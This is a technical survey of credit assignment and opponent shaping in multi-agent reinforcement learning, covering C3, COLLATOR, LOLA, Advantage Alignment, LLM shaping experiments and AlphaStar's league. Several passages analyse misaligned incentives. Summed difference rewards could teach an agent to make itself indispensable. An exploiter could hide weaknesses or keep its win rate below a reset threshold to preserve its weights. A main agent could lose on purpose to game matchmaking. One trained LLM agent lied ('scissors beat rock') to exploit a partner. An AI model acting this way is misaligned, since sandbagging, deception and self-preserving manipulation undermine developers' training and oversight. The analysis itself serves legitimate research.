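C3, or Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment, assigns credit to individual messages. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which presents it, argues that language-model teams have an advantage over teams in a physical environment, because an earlier moment can be restored from the record if the agents base their decisions only on recorded text. C3 resets the team to just before a message, replaces that message and lets the team continue. The later agents respond to the replacement, so comparing the outcomes accounts for everything the message caused.

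*The Trace Is the State* reports that the resulting estimates are unbiased, that their noise behaved as predicted in teams of two to ten agents, and that C3 trained a better team with fewer tokens. The last finding is surprising because C3 depends on re-running parts of conversations. For a conversation with ten messages of equal length, trying four replacements for each message would produce as much text as 22 complete conversations. Presumably the clearer signal means training needs fewer conversations, and a developer doesn't have to test every message.

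The paper that introduces C3 describes actually re-running the conversation, while a survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), says the method generally uses a language model to guess how the conversation would have gone. The original paper is the one to rely on here. The survey's general advice is still sound: developers should treat a model's estimate as a proxy unless they have calibrated it against real re-runs. So far, few methods work at the level of individual messages, and C3 is the only one in Zhang's catalogue that explicitly estimates a message's counterfactual effect.

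### Editing an orchestrator's plan

*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactuals to an orchestrator's decisions to tell which part of its plan was responsible for the result. An orchestrator is a model that divides up a task and assigns the parts to other models. Other systems train the orchestrator on one undivided reward.

The orchestrator, a model with 7 billion parameters, writes a plan that lists the workers. For each worker, the plan specifies a duty, a small, medium or large model to carry it out, and which other workers' output it receives. Training changes only the orchestrator. It writes four plans per task, and GRPO compares their rewards, which depend on the answer's correctness, the number of tokens used and the complexity of the plan. Then, for each valid plan, Chen and colleagues:

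1. Make at most one edit. They delete a link between two workers, replace a specific duty with a generic one, or move a worker to the next smaller model.
2. Run the edited plan and compare its reward with the original's.
3. Adjust the orchestrator to make the better version of the edited entry more likely, leaving the rest of the plan out of this adjustment.

They tested the result on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school maths) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra).

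| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 83.1% | 93.4% | 85.4% |
| GRPO with edits | 84.3% | 94.3% | 86.2% |
| GRPO with edits at double weight | 78.4% | 87.3% | 77.6% |

The gains in accuracy are small. On AQuA, the edits add two correct answers out of 254 questions. They have a larger effect on token use, with workers using 10% to 32% fewer tokens on these tests. Training required 21.6% more tokens, 8.90 million instead of 7.33 million, even though Chen and colleagues reused the output of workers that an edit didn't affect. At the end of training, a typical run used about 150 fewer tokens than without the edits, so it takes roughly 10,000 tasks to save as many tokens as the edits added to training.

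The proof for difference rewards doesn't cover COLLATOR, which adds a second training objective instead of subtracting a term from the reward. The added objective can favour behaviour that lowers the average reward. For example, Chen and colleagues give every difference in reward above 0.5 the same weight, to stop a few extreme results from dominating. Suppose a link between workers raises the reward by 0.1 on nine tasks and lowers it by 1.5 on a tenth. The link does harm on average, but the nine small gains have a weight of 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total, against 1 for the loss, so the added objective favours keeping the link. This could partly explain why doubling the objective's weight did so much damage, though the experiments don't establish the cause.

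### Choosing the default action

Foerster and colleagues criticised difference rewards because it is often unclear what the default action should be. The choice of default affects the direction of learning less than this criticism suggests. If the default in the three-agent example is "go to site C" instead of "be absent", the difference rewards become −1, −1 and 0 instead of 0, 0 and 1. Every agent's reward drops by 1, but an agent that moves from A to C still gains exactly 1. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* also notes that the advantages of difference rewards hold for other default values.

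A poor default mainly adds noise. For example, deleting the planner's message might confuse the coder so badly that the comparison barely shows whether the plan was good. Two ways to avoid this are to use a milder replacement, such as the generic duties in COLLATOR, or to average over what the agent might plausibly have done, as COMA does.

A developer can break the proof by accident in two ways, both more serious than choosing a poor default. One is to hold fixed the actions of teammates who were responding to the agent. If a developer deletes the planner's outline but keeps the program that the coder wrote from it, the program still passes its tests and the outline gets no credit. The subtracted score depends on the outline through the program, so it doesn't cancel. This problem doesn't arise within a step in COMA, because all units move at once, but in a conversation the developer has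 to re-run every teammate that read the agent's message.

The other mistake is to calculate a separate difference reward at each step and then add them up. An agent's action today can't change today's subtracted term, but it can change tomorrow's. Suppose A builds a tool on Monday, and A and B use it on Tuesday:

| Monday's choice | Tuesday's score with A | Tuesday's score without A | A's difference reward on Tuesday |
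|---|---|---|---|
| Documents the tool | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Leaves it undocumented | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Documentation raises the team's total score by 0.2 but lowers A's difference reward by 0.8, because B no longer depends on A. Training A on the sum of its difference rewards would therefore teach it to make itself indispensable. This follows from the formula, but researchers have not reported it from a training run. To fix the problem, the developer can judge Monday's choice by taking the team's total score from Monday onwards and subtracting the total it would have had if A had done the default on Monday. A's actual choice can't affect the subtracted total. COMA's critic makes this kind of comparison because it predicts the whole remaining return.

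### When the critic is wrong

A learned critic takes less compute than re-running the team, but errors in its estimates can train agents to behave wrongly. In the giving game, if the critic estimates B's gain from A's cooperation at 0.5 instead of the true 3, it predicts that cooperating lowers the team's return by 0.5, and COMA would then train A to defect. The reward still includes B's points, but the error has the same effect as reducing B's credit weight from 1 to about 0.17.

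COMA is exposed to this error because its critic estimates both the value of the agents' joint action and the baseline subtracted from it. The proof that subtracting the baseline adds no bias to the policy gradient doesn't cover errors in the joint action's estimated value. Foerster and colleagues also prove that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, but they assume that the critic has a suitable form and learns sufficiently faster than the policy. A large neural network might not meet these conditions.

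One answer is to use the return that the team actually received for the first half and the critic only for the subtracted half. A wrong prediction then adds noise but no bias, as long as the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Variance increases, though, because the actual return includes all the luck in the rest of the run. Where the team can be reset, a developer can also replace the critic with real re-runs, or use them to check it, as *The Trace Is the State* recommends. This gets harder once agents use tools that change something outside the conversation, because a developer can restore the files in a repository but can't take back an email an agent has sent.

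The critic's estimates most need checking when copies rarely give up reward to help a teammate. The critic then has few examples from which to learn the value of that help, and its errors can keep the behaviour from ever becoming common. Re-running even a small sample of these decisions would show whether the critic underestimates their value.

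## Shaping how another agent learns

The methods described so far credit an action with rewards from the same run. An action can also affect later runs, because the other agent trains on what happened. If A returns B's favours, B gets more reward from doing favours, and its next update makes it do more of them. A benefits from this in the next run, but ordinary training on A's own return doesn't credit that benefit to A's earlier actions, because the return covers only the current run.

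Algorithms that do give this credit perform what researchers call opponent shaping, although the "opponent" is often a possible partner.

### Looking one update ahead

Suppose A and B are separate models and play the giving game in turns. B moves first and gives with probability y. If B gives, A gives back with probability r. If B doesn't, A gives nothing. A gift again costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the other. The expected returns are

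V_A = y(3 − r)

V_B = y(3r − 1)

For simplicity, suppose training adjusts y and r directly. A loses 1 by giving back, so training A on its own return changes r by −y, pushing it towards zero. B learns to give only while r is above 1/3. Once A's training pushes r below 1/3, B's training lowers y too, and eventually neither gives anything.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, change what A is trained to improve. Their method, LOLA, has three steps:

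1. Predict B's next ordinary update, which moves B's weights θ_B by Δθ_B = η × ∂V_B/∂θ_B, where η is B's learning rate.
2. Take A's return as it would be after that update, V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B).
3. Differentiate this with respect to A's weights θ_A, treating Δθ_B as something that depends on them.

Earlier work had predicted the other agent's update and learned the best response to it. The third step makes A try to influence the update. For small updates, the push on A's weights becomes

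∂V_A/∂θ_A + η × (∂V_A/∂θ_B) × (∂²V_B/∂θ_A∂θ_B)

The first term is the ordinary own-return gradient. In the extra term, ∂V_A/∂θ_B is the amount A gains from a small change in B's policy. The second derivative is the effect of A's policy on the direction in which B learns, and η is how far B moves. (With many weights, these two factors are a vector and a matrix.)

In the example, A gains 3 − r when y rises by 1, and raising r by 1 increases B's payoff from giving by 3. LOLA therefore changes r in proportion to −y + 3η(3 − r), where η is B's learning rate. When both probabilities are 0.5, this equals −0.5 + 7.5η, which is positive if η is above 1/15. A then learns to give back more often, even though each gift still lowers A's payoff by 1.

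When both players move at once and play only one round, the extra term is zero. Whatever A does, B gains 1 by defecting, so A's policy can't change what B learns. To shape B's learning, A has to respond to something B has done.

LOLA extends A's episode to include B's next update but not B's reward, which matters only as a way for A to influence that update. If A gave B a reward that didn't depend on B's actions, B's total reward would rise but the direction of its learning wouldn't change, so A would get no credit.

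Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely. In each round, both players get −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A policy is five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table shows average rewards per round when the learners could calculate their gradients exactly.

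| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA learners | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. They played it with a probability of 81%, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. The probability fell to 66.4% when LOLA learners estimated their gradients from sampled games. An ordinary learner also did better against LOLA than against another ordinary learner, although it gained less than LOLA did.

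The formula requires B's weights or a model of them. In a game where two agents collect coins and each loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of the loser's colour, about 80% of the coins taken by LOLA agents that knew each other's weights were their own colour. For agents that had to infer a model from the other's behaviour, the share was about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from taking every coin.

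### Several games as one episode

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, lengthen the episode instead of differentiating through an update. Their learning-aware agent plays a series of games against ordinary learners such as B, which update after each game. The agent's memory and return both cover the whole series. If its behaviour in the first game makes B more cooperative in the second, its return includes the benefit. The incentivized episode therefore extends across B's updates, even though the designers may call each game an episode. The agent needs no access to B's weights or learning rule.

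If agent B plays 100 games in parallel before it updates, one reply from agent A contributes about a hundredth of the update, but the update changes B's behaviour in all 100 games. An algorithm that credits the reply only with later rewards in the same game would miss 99% of its effect. Meulemans and colleagues derive a rule that counts later rewards across the whole batch. When they ignored the batch, their agents ended up defecting.

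A longer horizon doesn't by itself make an agent generous. In the turn-taking game, A does best in the long run by keeping r just above 1/3. At r = 0.4, B earns 0.2 from each of its gifts, enough for training to keep reinforcing them, while A earns 2.6. Game theorists call this strategy extortion, and Meulemans and colleagues found that their agents learned to extort ordinary learners.

When two agents that had already learned extortion then trained against each other, they became cooperative. An extortionist still rewards its partner for cooperating, so each pushed the other towards cooperating more. But a group of only learning-aware agents from the start stayed in mutual defection. None of them updated between games in a series, so none could learn that its behaviour could change a partner's training. Groups that mixed ordinary and learning-aware agents cooperated reliably.

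This also explains why LOLA agents, in experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead but did badly when they looked many updates ahead. Each agent imagines its partner's updates, starting from the partner's real weights. After a few updates the imagined partner still resembles the real one, but after many it has become an ordinary learner that gives in to extortion, which the real partner won't do. Both agents then try to extort each other. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other without adapting in return.

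### A credit weight that depends on the past

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, get a similar effect without imagining any updates. They assume that B seeks its own return and is more likely to choose actions with higher expected returns. If B's earlier action was good for A, A can encourage B to repeat it by acting now in a way that increases B's return from it. A can reduce that return if the action was bad for A.

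Advantage Alignment therefore replaces A's advantage at step t with

(A's advantage at t) + w × (B's advantage at t)

where

w = βγ × Σ γ^(t−k) × (A's advantage at step k), summed over all earlier steps k

Here γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the effect, and w acts as a credit weight on B's reward. The weight changes during the game. It is positive if A has recently done better than expected and negative if A has done worse.

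The simultaneous giving game shows what this does. Suppose both players have been cooperating half the time, so that each averages 1 point per round. On average, cooperating now is then worth 0.5 less than A's usual choice to A and 1.5 more to B. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and counting only the previous round, the weights are:

| Previous round | A's advantage then | Weight on B's advantage now | Adjusted advantage of cooperating |
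|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | 0.81 | +0.7 |
| Only B cooperated | +2 | 1.62 | +1.9 |
| Only A cooperated | −2 | −1.62 | −2.9 |
| Both defected | −1 | −0.81 | −1.7 |

The last column is positive exactly when B cooperated in the previous round, so the update pushes A towards tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also found that their agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat in a 16-round prisoner's dilemma.

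LOLA provably performs a version of the same calculation under certain conditions. The extra term also provably vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, which keeps good equilibria stable. But permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium too, so the extra term can't move two agents out of it once they have settled there.

### Gifts that the receiver cannot see

Tit-for-tat works only if each player can see what the other did. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes a game where they can't. Two agents move around a grid, and each has a locked door. An agent earns a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and if both doors are open, each agent earns another 1. There is only one key, so the first agent to use it has to drop it before the other can open its door. An agent sees only the nine squares around it, and when it finds the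 key, it can't tell whether the other agent has already used it.

An agent loses nothing by leaving the key for the other, and both receive the shared reward. By the credit-weight test, the gift is inside the giver's episode. Even so, agents trained with any of the nine methods that Malenfant and Richards tried opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. One of the nine was COMA, which uses a counterfactual baseline. With several of the methods, agents stopped dropping the key altogether.

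Dropping the key leads to a reward only once the other agent has learned to find it and use it. Until then, there is little evidence that dropping it is useful, and the value of doing so keeps changing as the other agent learns. Telling each agent its own last action helped, presumably because the agent could then connect an earlier drop with a later reward. With this information, plain policy gradients did much better than random, though their success varied widely, while the more elaborate methods still failed.

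Malenfant and Richards then added a correction based on the same idea as LOLA. It is a second-order term for how the shared part of the reward changes as both agents' policies change. The term is scaled by a measure of how predictable the other agent's policy is. A "self-correction" version uses the agent's own policy in place of the other's, so it needs no access to the other agent.

In a longer experiment, plain policy gradients also reached a fairly high success rate. The correction mainly made learning steadier, and self-correction varied least. Two versions of LOLA reached similar typical success rates during training but were less stable. Malenfant and Richards note in the published version of their paper that self-correction requires the developer to know in advance which part of the reward is shared. The experiment is also better evidence for the correction than the derivation, which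 considers only successful episodes and treats some quantities as independent.

### Shaping that the algorithm does not build in

LOLA and related algorithms shape how other agents learn because their designers built shaping into them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained shaping through ordinary training in which each agent maximizes its own return.

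The agents are sequence models, networks that read the history of the game so far, and each has its own weights. They play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Half of an agent's games are against another learner and half are against a fixed strategy chosen at random, and the agent is not told which it is facing. To do well, it has to infer the opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves and adapt during the game.

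This ability also makes the agent vulnerable to extortion. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to cooperate just enough to get the frozen one to cooperate, and took the larger share of the reward. When they trained two such extortionists against each other, both became more cooperative, as in the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues. Agents trained on the full mixture of opponents also ended up cooperating. Agents ended up defecting against each other if they trained only against other learners or if the experimenters told them who the opponent was.

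Ordinary training can find this kind of shaping because the partner adapts within the 100 rounds, without any change to its weights, and the extortionist's gains count toward its normal return. Language models also adapt to what they have read in a conversation, so a developer who trains them in long interactions with varied partners might unintentionally produce the same behaviour.

A sacrifice in one game can improve a partner's behaviour in the next by changing the partner's weight updates, but ordinary training gives no credit for this if the return ends with the game. An outer loop that selects whole learners could reward it, as it did with cooperation between an agent's earlier and later selves. A language model with a goal that extends beyond the game might also reason that its partner will train on their conversation, and try to influence what the partner learns. The experiments by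 Weis and colleagues don't test that possibility, since extortion in their game benefits the extorter before the game ends.

### Language models as shapers and as targets

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested deliberate shaping between two copies of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. The copies started out identical but trained separately, and they played five episodes of 20 rounds each. The ordinary learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only after all five and trained on their total reward. The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes, so it could track how its opponent was changing.

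| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent earned a tenth of what it would have got from mutual defection. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The opponent may not have started defecting because a learner that cooperates 99% of the time rarely tries anything else. In the one-number model of the giving game, the push towards defection is only about a twenty-fifth as strong at 99% cooperation as at 50%.

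Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where both do best if they hunt the stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. Ordinary learners settled on the hare in 90% of runs, but with a shaper they consistently hunted the stag.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper cooperated and the opponent defected. When only one player receives the team return, the other can therefore exploit that player.

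These experiments used one small model and games with two possible moves, chosen by writing a single token. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and one game that involves conversation. In each round, the players divide ten coins. Each player is privately shown a rock, paper or scissors hand, and the coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages and then submit their claims. They average 50 points each if they are honest and always give the coins to the player who values them more, but only 27.5 if both always claim everything.

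Training agents on their own returns made every model tested greedy in this game and two others. The table compares this method with training on summed rewards and with Advantage Alignment.

| Training | Score against itself | Score against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

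Agents trained on summed rewards are the best partners but also the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment achieve less joint gain but lose very little to a greedy opponent.

A model that has finished training can also shape how another agent learns. Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent against it to maximize the new agent's own return. The new agent learned to cooperate because the frozen agent punished greedy play. When they trained an agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI set to low reasoning effort, the agent learned to exploit that model. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Stronger models released since then might not accept such a claim, but the experiment shows that a cooperative model needs some way of responding to exploitation.

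The method is still unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs ended up producing malformed text. Training also requires the other player's advantages, which a developer has in self-play but wouldn't normally have for another company's agent.

LOLA also requires a lot of computation, which Piche and colleagues describe as growing with the square of the number of weights. Software can avoid writing out the full matrix of second derivatives, because the update needs only the matrix's product with one vector. But the estimates would still be noisy, as Garcia Segura and colleagues point out.

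### When the other learner has the same weights

LOLA's formula treats θ_A and θ_B as separate parameters. If A and B are instances of one model, they share weights, so an update to B also changes A. When A returns B's gift, the algorithm reinforces giving in the shared weights, so A's response influences how its own model will play the next time it moves first.

Extortion is pointless when one model plays both seats of the turn-taking game equally often, because whatever one copy extorts, another copy loses. Suppose the first mover always gives. At r = 0.4, the second mover earns 2.6 and the first earns 0.2, for a total of 2.8. At r = 1, they earn 2 each, for a total of 4.

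Training on the team return reinforces giving back within the same game, so the developer doesn't need to look ahead to get the better result. Training on each agent's own return still pushes r towards zero, just as it pushes cooperation towards zero in the simultaneous game. A's reply also affects the shared weights through B's update, but the reply gets no credit for that effect. A model could exploit the effect only by reasoning about its own training.

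Self-correction in the hidden-gifts task fits copies with shared weights unusually well. Each agent uses its own policy in place of the other's, which is an approximation for separate agents, but copies have the same policy.

Piche and colleagues apply Advantage Alignment in self-play, using the same weights for both players. The method assumes a partner that responds in its own interest, although both players actually change together. This assumption is useful if the finished model will interact with unfamiliar agents, because the model learns to reciprocate. If the model will only interact with its own copies, training on the sum of both players' rewards is simpler and earned 8 points more in the coin-splitting game.

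In some training games, the model plays a frozen copy of itself from earlier in training instead of its current copy. These older copies made a large difference in a second game, where players divide several kinds of item without talking and greedy play earns 82.5. Advantage Alignment earned 111.4 with the older copies and 82.7 without them. Training the model only to maximize its own return, with the same mixture of opponents, earned 83.5, so the older copies weren't sufficient on their own.

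## AlphaStar's league

Older frozen copies were also central to AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that in 2019 reached the highest league of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained it in a league, a population of learners and frozen copies that play one another. The designers included some learners only to make others stronger, so the reward that trained these learners differed from the designers' reason for including them.

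### Who plays whom

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which need different tactics. AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human play using 971,000 recorded games. They then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

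The league had twelve learners, each with its own weights. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time, the system saved a frozen copy of a learner and added it to the league as a possible opponent. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 of these frozen players.

| Learner | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | What the learner does next |
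|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen players; 15% frozen main agents that it can no longer beat and frozen main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Continues, and never resets |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some of their frozen copies while it wins less than 20% of games | After it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Resets to the imitation-trained weights |
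| League exploiter | All frozen players | After it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | Resets with a probability of 25% |

Self-play makes up 35% of the main agent's games, but the term is loose because the opponent can be the current main agent of another race, which has different weights. If there are no forgotten players or strong exploiters to practise against, the 15% of games set aside for them also goes to self-play.

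Frozen players don't all appear equally often. If a learner beats a certain player with probability x, the system normally selects that player in proportion to (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength. With three frozen players to choose from, the shares would be:

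| Learner's win rate against the player | Share under 1 − x | Share under (1 − x)² | Share under x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

A main agent that met all past players equally often could fail to learn a counter to a rare strategy that always beats it, since the losses would hardly affect its average result. The weighting forces it to learn to counter such strategies.

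### What the opponents contribute

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and 10 billion steps of training. The ratings are Elo scores, which estimate skill from game results. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Rating | Worst win rate against a past version |
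|---|---|---|
| All frozen players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Frozen players, mostly hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half hard frozen players | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent that trains only against its current self becomes strong but forgets how to beat its earlier versions. Adding frozen players to its opponents prevents most of the forgetting without lowering its rating.

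Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. A 284-point lead corresponds to winning roughly 70% of games. The same additions raised a measure of how well the whole league performs against other leagues from 6% to 35% and then 62%. These gains are large, although the opponents used for the ratings included 20 early league exploiters from a full league, which may favour agents that trained against similar opponents.

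The exploiters tend to be specialists. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles (A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A) that involved at least one exploiter. Only about 200 cycles involved main agents alone, because newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

### An exploiter's reward and its purpose

Every learner in the league trains on the results of its own games. Agents are also penalized for departing from the imitation-trained policy, and main agents sometimes earn extra reward for following a human opening, but neither term depends on another member's success. During training, the network that predicts an agent's result also receives the opponent's observations. In a test against fixed opponents, this raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%. As with COMA's critic, the extra information helps the agent learn from its own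 reward without adding any other agent's reward to its training.

Suppose a main exploiter discovers an early attack that the Protoss main agent can't stop. The exploiter gets a reward of 1 for each win and the main agent gets −1, so the main agent's updates train it to defend against the attack. The designers want this improvement, but it will lower the exploiter's reward in later games. The exploiter's return covers only one game, so the update on its attack counts the win but not the reward it later loses because the main agent improved.

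If the exploiter's return covered many games, it would have a reason to use the attack sparingly. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1. If the exploiter attacks in every game, it wins 90% of the first 1,000 games, but the main agent then learns a defence and the exploiter wins only 10% of the next 9,000. Its total is 800 − 7,200 = −6,400. If occasional use wins 60% of all 10,000 games without provoking a defence, the total is +2,000. A longer episode could therefore teach the exploiter to hide the main agent's weaknesses, which it was meant to expose.

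The reset creates a similar conflict. A main exploiter that wins more than 70% of its games against all three main agents goes back to its starting weights, while a less successful one can keep training until the time limit. An agent that wanted to preserve its current weights would do better to keep its win rate just below 70%, but training on single games gives the exploiter no reason to do that.

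Over the 44 days, the main exploiters' performance declined, while the main agents beat a growing share of a separate set of test opponents that followed particular human strategies. The designers saw this as a good sign because the main agents were becoming harder to exploit.

An exploiter can also train for the same reward but be too weak to serve its purpose, since a main agent learns little from opponents it already beats. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce the league with less computing power. The exploiters would have needed more than ten days per round to train for as many steps between resets as in AlphaStar. With shorter rounds, they still trained to win but were too weak to catch up with the main agent, which never reset, and the gap widened as training went on.

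AlphaStar's algorithm doesn't measure whether an exploiter has helped a main agent. The designers tested whether exploiters helped by comparing whole leagues with and without them. Those comparisons could lead the designers to keep the exploiter role, but they weren't a basis for selecting one exploiter's weights over another's.

### Losing on purpose

A main agent's results also determine which opponents the matchmaking assigns it later, so it could get easier games by deliberately losing to weak players.

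Suppose the league has only two frozen players, and the agent can beat them 90% and 30% of the time. If the system selects opponents in proportion to 1 − x, where x is the agent's recorded win rate against each player, the easy player appears in 12.5% of games and the agent wins 37.5% overall. If the agent loses to the easy player on purpose until its recorded win rate against that player falls to 50%, that player will appear in about 42% of games. When the agent starts trying again, it wins 55% of its games until its recorded win rate against the easy player rises.

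This follows from the formula, but Vinyals and colleagues don't report any such behaviour. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but hidden, because the update on a deliberate loss counts only the lost game. An outer loop that copied the main agents with the best overall win rates could reveal it. Krueger and colleagues also note that the behaviour can still occur by accident when the incentive is hidden. Accidental losses are useful in AlphaStar because, if a main agent forgets how to beat an old opponent, the system schedules that opponent more often until the agent relearns how.

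### Which AlphaStar used selection

The twelve learners in the final AlphaStar kept fixed roles and never overwrote one another's weights, so the population was trained without evolution. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the three types of learner differ only in whom they play against, when frozen copies of them are saved and how likely they are to be reset. A reset restores the imitation-trained weights, not those of a more successful learner.

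An earlier version, which won all ten games against two professional players in December 2018, worked differently. Outside researchers described it as using population-based training, the outer loop that led short-sighted agents to cooperate in the toy game. Its results therefore can't show what the final league selected for, and the ablations above apply only to the final design.

### Capture the flag

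Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) describe a clearer case of selection in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained 30 agents, each with its own weights, to play capture the flag in a video game. Two teams of two try to take each other's flag and carry it back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

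A reward for winning came too rarely for the agents to learn from it alone. Each agent therefore had an internal reward, a table of weights for 13 events, such as picking up the flag or being hit by an opponent. Three of the events are things a teammate does. The game's standard scoring gives a player 6 points for its own capture and 5 for a teammate's, but 1 for picking up the flag and nothing when a teammate does. These weights do much the same job as team spirit in OpenAI Five, except that an outer loop adjusts them. For each agent, it periodically:

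1. Picks another agent at random.
2. Uses their ratings to estimate which would win if two copies of one played two copies of the other.
3. If one is far enough ahead, overwrites the other's weights, internal reward and learning settings with those of the better agent.
4. Considers each inherited reward weight and most settings for a random change, which happens 5% of the time and raises or lowers the value by 20%.
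5. Waits at least 1,000 games before trying further changes.

Jaderberg and colleagues give a threshold of 70% for step 3, but they don't make clear which agent's chance of winning it refers to. If it refers to the better agent's, that agent must lead by about 74 points under their rating formula.

The inner training raises an agent's internal reward, while the outer loop selects for team victories. An agent might give up a capture of its own to protect a teammate who is carrying the flag. If its internal reward favours its own captures, this choice lowers that reward. But if the team wins more often as a result, the agent's rating rises, so the outer loop doesn't select against helping.

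This selection for teamwork doesn't depend on the teammate being a copy. Every training game uses four different members of the population, and the formula calculates a team's strength by adding its members' ratings, so an agent's rating reflects how much it contributes alongside varied partners. Two copies might cooperate unusually well through a private convention, but the formula leaves out any advantage they have only when playing together.

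Jaderberg and colleagues then tested how well pairs of identical agents collected flags without opponents. Agents from a population with standard scoring collected 14 flags per match, compared with 23 for otherwise similar agents whose internal rewards had evolved. Better navigation could explain part of the difference. The researchers plot how three of the 13 reward weights changed, but none of the three concerns a teammate, so the plot doesn't show whether selection made agents value a teammate's success more.

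This population had no exploiters, and people found weaknesses in its agents. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional game testers could consistently beat a pair of agents by avoiding the agents' preferred routes. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

### When selection favours a lineage

Following a lineage, a chain of agents linked by copying and further training, helps show what an outer loop rewards. Each AlphaStar main agent belongs to one lineage that runs through all 44 days of training, with frozen copies branching off it. In capture the flag, when the outer loop copies a successful agent over another, the successful agent's lineage gains a branch and the other agent's lineage ends.

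Selection can favour a member that gives up reward for its successors or relatives if three conditions hold:

- **Heritable behaviour.** The copies tend to behave like the member they came from, and lineages differ in how they behave.
- **A channel of influence.** The member's actions affect how well its successors or relatives do.
- **Selection on later or group results.** The choice of which members to copy depends on results that include those effects.

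Enough of the benefit must also reach the member's own lineage. Suppose a member gives up c and creates a benefit b for another member. If a fraction f of such benefits goes to its own lineage and the rest goes to random members, selection favours the sacrifice roughly when f × b > c, which biologists call Hamilton's rule. The threshold of about one half in the toy game follows from this rule.

| System | Do successors inherit behaviour? | Can a member affect successors or relatives? | Does copying depend on the affected results? |
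|---|---|---|---|
| Toy game with population-based training | Yes | Yes, through the next step's reward | Yes |
| AlphaStar's main agents | Yes | Yes, through matchmaking | No, they don't replace one another |
| AlphaStar's main exploiters | No, after each reset | Yes, by provoking a defence | No |
| AlphaStar's league exploiters | Yes, unless they reset | Yes, by provoking a defence | No |
| Capture the flag | Yes | Yes within a game, but little between games | Yes, through team victories |

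AlphaStar's league does not meet the last condition for any type of learner, because no lineage can expand by replacing another. Its main agents do have long lineages and can influence their own future opponents.

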